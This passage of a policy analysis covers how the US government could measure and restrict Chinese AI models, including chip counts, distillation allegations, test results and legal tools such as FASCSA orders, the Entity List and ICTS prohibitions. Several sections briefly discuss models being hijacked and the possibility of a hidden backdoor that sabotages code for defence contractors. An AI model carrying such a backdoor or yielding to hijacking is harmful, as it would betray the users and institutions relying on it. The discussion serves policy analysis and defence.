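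The House investigators concluded that much of this use is hard to track. They obtained documents from only three companies, which they had chosen for their interest in Chinese models, so the findings can't give a national rate.

The Census Bureau already asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI, and it could add a question about Chinese models. But many managers wouldn't know the answer. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both integrated models from Zhipu, according to Just Security, so a company's programmers may use one without anyone deciding to buy it. The survey should also ask the software suppliers.

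### Releases, military purchases and revenue

These three indicators are weaker, and a short report could cover them in a page.

- **Model releases.** SemiAnalysis's total of 857 treats a tiny speech model and Kimi K3 as equal. A list of major releases, with dates, licences and CAISI's scores, would be more useful.
- **Military purchases.** CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a 2020 CSET estimate of more than $1.6 billion a year for AI. That is about 1% of the $158 billion that a consultancy estimates China spent on military procurement in 2024. The AI estimate is older than ChatGPT, and CSET's newer procurement study counts contracts, not total spending.
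- **Revenue.** No public total covers the seven developers that Remler follows. Zhipu and MiniMax have to publish accounts because they are listed companies, while Alibaba and Tencent combine AI with much larger businesses and DeepSeek is private. Revenue also misses free use, such as Airbnb's and DoorDash's.

### Chips and computing capacity

Officials care most about chips because US export controls restrict them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that Chinese chips still trail Nvidia's and that the gap in computing power remains significant. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* adds that Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips remotely in third countries such as Malaysia. A count of chips inside China would miss those chips.

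Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely. Reuters identified more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) says that $10 billion of restricted chips have reached Chinese companies and the military. The Reuters figure covers only the projects that reporters could find, and it includes the value of the whole projects rather than just the chips.

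A report should therefore give a range, and count separately the chips China makes, those it imports legally, those smugglers bring in and those its companies rent abroad, because each category calls for a different response. Inspecting data centres in Malaysia, for example, won't stop Huawei from making chips.

### What distillation is and who is accused of it

Even a perfect chip count would not predict how good Chinese models will be, partly because of distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that show the reasoning step by step are especially valuable. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights, and it avoids much of the work of figuring out what a good answer looks like.

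Distillation is a normal technique when a company uses its own models or has permission to use another company's. The dispute is about Chinese developers who allegedly used false accounts and middlemen to get around American companies' terms of use.

The suspicions go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to an article in Just Security. The accusations became much more specific in 2026:

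| Date | Accuser | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek staff hid their access behind third-party routers and resellers |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| April | White House | "Industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly from China; no company named |
| July | White House | Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 |
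| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens |

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes OpenAI's memo to the House select committee on China. Defense One (2026) covers the April memo. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) covers the July accusation, which the administration made while defending open-weight models in general.

### How strong is the evidence?

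Anthropic published the most useful numbers. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with MiniMax, 3.4 million with Moonshot and 150,000 with DeepSeek, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. But even 150,000 good answers could help, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to teach smaller models to reason.

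These totals are plausible, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Distillation is also hard to tell from ordinary use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NPR (2026) it was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Even proof that a company collected the answers would not show how much those answers improved its model.

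The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Their advisory names the American models that each developer allegedly used, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they should correct or explain the dates.

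The claim about Kimi K3 has a similar limit. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but those answers can hardly explain how it did the rest of the work of building a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

The published evidence makes it likely that Chinese developers collected American models' answers on a large scale. It doesn't show that they would be far behind without those answers.

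The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's February allegations when The Next Web wrote about them in April, though it had earlier said its training data came from ordinary web pages. China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington is using the issue to prepare export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms.

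### Why distillation spoils forecasts from chip counts

A simple forecast might assume that a model's ability depends only on the computing power used to train it. Let $R$ be the American developers' computing power divided by a Chinese developer's, and $g$ the factor by which the American figure grows each year. If distillation lets the Chinese developer reach the same ability with $1/d$ of the computing power, its expected lag in years is

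$$L = \frac{\log(R/d)}{\log g}$$

If American computing power is four times China's and grows fourfold a year, the lag without distillation is one year. If distillation halves the computing power the Chinese developer needs ($d = 2$), the lag falls to six months with the same number of chips.

Nobody outside these companies knows $d$, and it can change quickly. If American developers blocked most distillation, the lag could grow with no change in export controls, and officials might wrongly credit the controls. Chan told the House select committee that Chinese laboratories also save computing power in legitimate ways, such as storing numbers with less precision.

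The same problem affects cost estimates. The three agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said in its own paper that the figure also excluded earlier research and experiments.

Chip counts are still useful because a developer that uses distillation to help train a model still needs chips to run it for millions of customers. A report should use chip counts mainly to estimate how many users Chinese companies can serve, and rely on CAISI's tests to assess what the models can do.

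### What existing reports leave out

| Report | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's annual report on China's military | The PLA's forces, plans and use of new technology | Prices and use by American companies |
| US-China Commission's annual report | Trade, chips, export controls and military demand | Its own tests of models |
| Congressional investigations | Internal company documents and testimony | Regular updates and a representative sample |
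| Stanford's AI Index | Research, models and investment worldwide | Classified information and most private company data |

FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, calls the lack of a yearly assessment of China's AI "a key gap" in government reporting. That is fair, but a new report shouldn't repeat what existing reports do well. Commerce could use the Pentagon's figures on military spending and Stanford's on research, and have its own staff study chips, prices and use. The Senate bill would also direct agencies to reuse existing work.

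### How the government can get the data

The bills in Congress would require Commerce to write a report, but they wouldn't require companies to give it any information. The Senate version says only that officials "may consult" industry. Commerce would have to rely on other powers:

| Method | Who must answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Nobody | Companies choose what to publish |
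| Voluntary requests | Nobody | Companies with something to hide can refuse |
| Defense Production Act survey | American companies that receive it | Needs a link to national defence |
| New reporting duty | Anyone in US jurisdiction whom Congress names | Needs a new law |

Public sources include company accounts, download counts, Chinese procurement notices and satellite pictures of data centres. Commerce can start with these immediately.

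Commerce could ask the big cloud companies to volunteer monthly totals on each Chinese model. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, which can slow even a voluntary survey. Commerce could avoid this delay by starting with fewer than ten companies, since a handful would cover much of the market for large models.

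Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information about the industries that national defence depends on. The Commerce Department used this power in 2024 to survey companies about Chinese-made chips in American products, and about half the companies didn't know where their chips came from. Anyone who deliberately refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a company like Amazon, but the threat of prison would probably deter its executives.

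The survey power has limits. Commerce can use it only while Congress keeps renewing it. The act also restricts publication of confidential answers, so a report could give totals but not Microsoft's own figures. The link to defence is easy to show for a cloud company that serves the Pentagon, but harder for a food delivery company that uses Qwen to answer complaints. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make American developers report on their most powerful models. Critics said he had stretched the act, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

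Export control law also lets Commerce demand records from American chip exporters, which can show where Nvidia's customers said the chips were going.

A new law could require the largest hosts, cloud companies and software suppliers to report their use of Chinese models every six months. Confidential reports to the Commerce Department would produce better data than the website notices the administration has considered, because companies could give actual quantities without alarming their customers. Congress should exempt small companies, whose use adds little to the total.

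None of these powers would work on a developer in Beijing with no American business. Congress could make reporting a condition of selling in the United States, but Chinese law might forbid the company to comply, and anyone could still download its open weights. The government would still depend on intelligence and what the company chose to publish to learn about Moonshot's chips and training plans.

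## What can the government do with its findings, and where does the law limit it?

The US government can keep a Chinese model out of its own systems without testing it, as it did with DeepSeek's products in July 2026. It has much more trouble stopping private companies from using a model. The Commerce Department's best tool for that is its programme on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), but as of early December 2026 the department does not appear to have used it on any AI developer.

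The main tools run roughly from mildest to strongest:

| Tool | Legal basis | What the government must show | Who has to obey | AI developers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban | Each agency's control of its own computers | Nothing specific | The agency's staff | DeepSeek |
| List of Chinese military companies | Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 | Ties to China's military or its suppliers | The Pentagon and some contractors | Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu |
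| Supply-chain exclusion order | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | A risk of sabotage, spying or data theft through a product | Agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek, and the American company Anthropic |
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Specific facts linking a company to activity against US security or foreign policy | Anyone who sends it US technology | Zhipu |
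| Sanctions | Mainly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) | Conduct described in an executive order or a law | All Americans | Shanghai Zhisuan Technology |
| ICTS prohibition | IEEPA and Executive Order 13873 of 2019 | An undue or unacceptable risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Anyone under US jurisdiction | None known |

### Device bans and purchasing rules

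An agency can ban an app from its own devices in a day. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, about a week after the release of R1. Three days later NASA told its staff not to use DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices, according to LexBlog. The Navy, the Commerce Department and several states also banned it. CAISI's first evaluation came out eight months later, but the risk of an app that sends users' questions to China was clear without testing the model.

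The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies was at first mostly a public warning, but Congress later attached purchasing bans to it, as National Law Review explains. Since 30 June 2026, the law has barred the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu that month. Nine Republican lawmakers had asked it to add DeepSeek too, according to Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge Pentagon To Add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to List of Firms* (2025), but Mondaq doesn't name DeepSeek among the notable additions.

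This list depends on a company's ties, not on test scores, so Alibaba would stay on it even if Qwen passed every security test.

### The order against DeepSeek

A supply-chain order also applies to contractors. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes the procedure. A council of officials from several agencies recommends an order, and the company has 30 days to reply. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The company then has 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

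The civilian order against DeepSeek took effect on 24 July 2026. It required agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had, or ask CISA for an exception. Contractors must check whether they used DeepSeek in government work and report any use they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders without giving reasons.

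Companies without federal contracts can ignore all three orders. According to the regulations in the government's online eCFR, the law doesn't require anyone else to remove a product.

The civilian order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A chatbot that runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly qualifies. But the phrase could also cover a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, or a payroll program whose author once asked DeepSeek for help with a few lines of code. Most contractors would have no way to find out about such help. DHS should specify how far back in a product's development contractors have to check.

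Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House committee report among the sources for the order, but not CAISI's hijacking results. If DHS left those results out, it missed the best published reason for removing downloaded copies, which send nothing to China.

The 2018 act applies to American companies too. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though only for Pentagon purchases, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's removal on a broad reading of the act. DeepSeek would probably struggle to win an appeal in the same court.

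### What Congress has done

In December 2025 Congress passed a law against using DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, describes a provision of this kind with exceptions for national security and research.

Wider bans do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI on a government list of foreign adversaries' products, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A narrower Senate bill would cover only the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Depending on how a court read those words, an agency might still be able to run DeepSeek's weights on its own server.

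Congress could put either ban into the 2027 defence bill, but that bill had stalled too. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's draft.

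### The Entity List

The Entity List restricts what Americans can send to a listed company, but not what they can get from it. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. American suppliers now need a licence to send Zhipu Nvidia chips, but the listing doesn't stop a US hospital, for example, from downloading Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model.

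Zhipu still released a model as strong as GLM-5.2 seventeen months later. This doesn't prove that the listing failed, because Zhipu might have done better with more chips.

National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that an American company can still break export rules through its dealings with a Chinese model. For example, an engineer might need a licence to privately send Zhipu technical help with a fault in GLM-5.2, but generally wouldn't need one to publish the fix openly.

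Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (June 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had delayed the blacklisting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If that is right, diplomatic concerns decided the matter rather than the evidence about DeepSeek.

In November 2026, Commerce announced a rule requiring American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres outside China that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule may slow the next Chinese model, but it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

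Commerce has also used export law on American models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The claim that access to a model counts as an export was new, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and until then the government restricted it more tightly than any Chinese model. Commerce can't use the same argument to keep GLM-5.2 out, because an American who downloads it is importing it.

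### Sanctions

Treasury sanctions usually freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. According to Just Security, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in the summer of 2026 to sanction Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. He does not appear to have done so by early December.

In October, the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a small Chinese AI company, and four related entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The company's founder, Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, was convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets, though part of his conviction was overturned in August.

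Ding's prosecution is a poor precedent for distillation because it was about confidential information from inside a company, whereas a distiller collects answers that the company sends to customers. Using a false account to get them may break the terms of service, or even the law, but an answer that any customer can buy is probably not a trade secret. The government would have a stronger case if it alleged fraud or unauthorised access to computers.

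Full sanctions on Moonshot would probably force Amazon to end its revenue-sharing deal for Kimi K3. A company that already had the weights and paid Moonshot nothing would have to work out whether running them still counted as dealing with Moonshot.

### How an ICTS prohibition works

The ICTS programme depends on a national emergency that President Trump declared in May 2019. Presidents have to renew it every year, and Trump did so in May 2026, as the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) records. While it lasts, Commerce can prohibit Americans from buying, importing, installing or using a technology if:

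- the company that makes or supplies it is owned or controlled by a foreign adversary, or subject to its jurisdiction
- the transaction involves property in which a foreign country or person has an interest
- it poses an undue or unacceptable risk, for example to critical infrastructure or national security.

Any developer based in China meets the first condition. The second is easy to meet for Kimi K3 because Moonshot expects a share of the revenue from companies that sell access to it. It's harder to meet for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu gave away under the MIT licence. Zhipu may still hold a copyright in the model, but it gets nothing when an American company downloads a copy from an American website. Test results can help only with the third condition.

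### The Kaspersky precedent: one company

In June 2024 Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales within a month and updates by the end of September. People who already had the software could keep using it at their own risk.

Just Security explains that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that the software had privileged access to its users' computers. Commerce found that combination unacceptable regardless of how well the software caught viruses.

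The same argument is strong against Moonshot's own API, because Moonshot is subject to Chinese law and sees whatever its API customers send. Commerce would need little help from CAISI to make that case.

Kaspersky's software kept contacting the company for updates, so Russian officials could have ordered Kaspersky to misuse it at any time. But Moonshot can't read or change a downloaded copy of K3 that runs on a hospital's server. It could do harm through that copy only if the cause was already in the weights when the hospital downloaded them, and Commerce would need other evidence of that.

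### The connected-vehicle precedent: a class of technology

In January 2025 Commerce issued a broader rule for cars, prohibiting certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software that connect cars to the outside world, as well as software for automated driving, whichever company made them. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, so manufacturers have time to find other suppliers.

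Applied to AI, a rule like this might prohibit Chinese models from acting as agents inside water, power or hospital systems, rather than naming Moonshot. A utility could no longer let K3 operate its pumps, but a restaurant could still use it to summarise reviews.

Tests would help Commerce decide what the rule should restrict. If Chinese models were much easier to hijack than the alternatives, but only when they could send messages or run code, the rule could restrict agents but not programs that only summarise text. If a good filter removed the weakness, Commerce could allow hosts that use one.

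Cars are easier to regulate, though, because a carmaker can trace a modem to its factory, while a software company may not know that the model it bought started out as Qwen. The car rule also exempts most open-source software, which it describes as human-readable source code. Model weights aren't human-readable, so the exemption wouldn't automatically cover them, but open-weight developers would certainly ask for a similar one.

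### How much do test results matter legally?

Test results matter very little for device bans, the military list and the Entity List, and only a little more for a ban on a Chinese company's API. They matter most for downloaded weights, because the argument based on Chinese jurisdiction is weakest there.

The legal case for a ban also depends on what the test measured. A capability score shows that a model is good at something, which is rarely a legal reason to stop people using it. A high hijacking rate is better evidence for a ban, because the ban would protect the people it applies to. Proof of a backdoor that sabotaged code for defence contractors would be better still.

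Courts also review the evidence more closely for some decisions than for others. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Entity List from the usual court review of agency decisions, so Zhipu would have a hard time arguing that its listing was arbitrary. ICTS decisions have no such exemption, so Commerce would have to explain its reasons and address the evidence against them.

Courts can reject weak evidence even in national security cases. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from putting the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of its list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had relied on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and a Chinese award to its founder. A court could also block a ban on K3 if the evidence were equally thin. Results from a reproducible test that compared K3 with American models would be much harder to challenge.

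### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It covers publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs, in any format and whether or not anyone pays for them.

In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA, relying on the same national emergency that supports the ICTS programme. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because TikTok's videos were informational materials, which the exemption covers.

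No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. A company that wanted to keep using GLM-5.2 could argue that the weights are a published file of numbers, and that people mainly use the model to answer questions, much like an encyclopedia on a CD-ROM. Commerce could reply that the file is a working tool that can run a cyberattack, and that it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, which people also downloaded as a file. Commerce's argument seems stronger for a model that acts as an agent than for one that only writes text.

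The exemption would protect continuing business with a Chinese developer less. Treasury's sanctions rules generally don't extend it to material that doesn't exist yet. If a court read the exemption the same way under the ICTS power, Amazon might be free to offer the finished K3 weights but not to pay Moonshot to customise the next version.

Congress can avoid the problem by passing a separate law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. That law probably doesn't cover DeepSeek's chatbot, because it applies to apps on which users share content with each other.

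### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits even Congress. Americans who want to publish, study or read the output of DeepSeek's models have First Amendment rights, although DeepSeek itself has none in China. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

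Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report to the president, collects arguments on both sides. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, told NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer as software does, and that people who publish them have a protected interest in doing so. Mozilla also compared weights to source code, which several courts have treated as speech. The law professor G.S. Hans said AI companies might rely on *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about export controls on encryption software.

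Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues the opposite in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The comparison with source code is weak because programmers write code and use it to explain ideas to each other, while nobody writes weights by hand or can understand them by reading them. But a researcher who publishes a modified copy of R1 to show how censorship works is trying to communicate something, so a total ban on sharing weights would still raise a serious free-speech problem.

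The government's reason for banning a model may matter more in court than whether model weights count as speech. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, relying mainly on the government's concern about the data TikTok collected on Americans, which was unrelated to the content of the videos. Courts are much less likely to uphold laws that target a point of view.

CAISI's political tests are therefore risky evidence for a ban on private use. If Commerce banned R1 because it repeats Chinese talking points, the ban would resemble the restriction on propaganda in *Lamont*. Commerce would do better to rely on CAISI's hijacking results. It can't cite data collection as a reason to ban weights that run on a user's own machine.

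The government has much more freedom on its own systems. An agency that doesn't want a biased model to write its briefings can choose another one.

### What a ban can't reach

Just Security notes that a ban can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Commerce could stop Amazon from selling access to K3 and Hugging Face from distributing it. Commerce could also ban the continued use of downloaded copies, but inspectors would have trouble finding a copy that a company had renamed and put on a private server.

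A ban would therefore mostly affect large, law-abiding companies. It would help protect them from hijacking or from depending on Chinese suppliers, but it would do much less to stop criminals, who would get the file from a foreign website.

### Should the government ban Chinese models?

House investigators want Chinese models out of government systems and federal contract work. The best argument for acting early, and perhaps going further, is that no test can rule out a backdoor, so even a clean result would prove little. While officials wait, companies become more dependent on the models, which makes a later ban more disruptive.

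Remler wants to restrict Chinese models too, but only after publishing evidence. He thinks a rush to ban them is "bound to fail", because a ban without that evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He would first test the models and write standards, then use the results to decide which models, developers and uses an ICTS rule should cover. In the meantime, he would slow Chinese developers with tighter chip controls and sanctions on distillation.

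A third group thinks restrictions would do more harm than good. NTIA collected many of this group's arguments in 2024, when the debate was about restricting open weights in general. Researchers use open weights to study safety and bias, so restrictions could slow that work or drive it abroad. Restrictions would also do little to reduce the risks if other countries kept publishing powerful models, as China has. NTIA recommended monitoring open models for the time being instead of restricting them.

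A ban on Chinese models would hurt some American developers and help others. Anysphere would have to rebuild its Kimi-based coding model, while American companies that publish their own open-weight models would no longer face their cheapest competitors. Damage to research is easier to avoid, and any ban should let researchers and security companies keep testing Chinese models. CrowdStrike, for example, needed R1's weights to find the flaws in the code the model writes.

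Beijing might also retaliate. After DHS published its order on DeepSeek, China's commerce ministry threatened to take "all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times. The ban covered only civilian agencies and their contractors, so a ban on private use would probably provoke a stronger response.

Supporters of early bans are right that officials don't need to wait for tests before protecting government systems. Their argument that no test can rule out a backdoor is weaker for private companies, because it applies to every model, including American ones. To ban only Chinese models, the government has to argue that a Chinese developer is more likely to have planted a backdoor. That suspicion is reasonable given Chinese law, but it rests more on intelligence and politics than on testing.

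### When officials want a particular result

The Commerce Department runs CAISI as well as the Entity List and the ICTS programme. If the department's leaders have already decided to ban K3, they could push CAISI to choose the tests on which K3 does worst, or to publish only the bad results.

This would also be a legal risk. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason seemed "contrived". Lawyers for Moonshot or for an American host would look for the same problem in a ban on K3. They would search for emails showing that officials wanted the ban before they had the evidence, and they would quote Lutnick's comments on the first DeepSeek evaluation.

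Officials may also want a model to look safer than it is. A finding that Qwen sabotages code could be very inconvenient in the weeks before a summit with Xi, and the Commerce Department has already withheld its R1 results for months.

CAISI can protect itself from both kinds of pressure by publishing its test plan before it gets the weights and releasing every result. The officials who propose restrictions should work separately and see the results when everyone else does, except for details that must stay secret. If they wanted to ban K3 anyway, they could cite Chinese law or intelligence, but they would have to do so openly instead of claiming that the tests required a ban.
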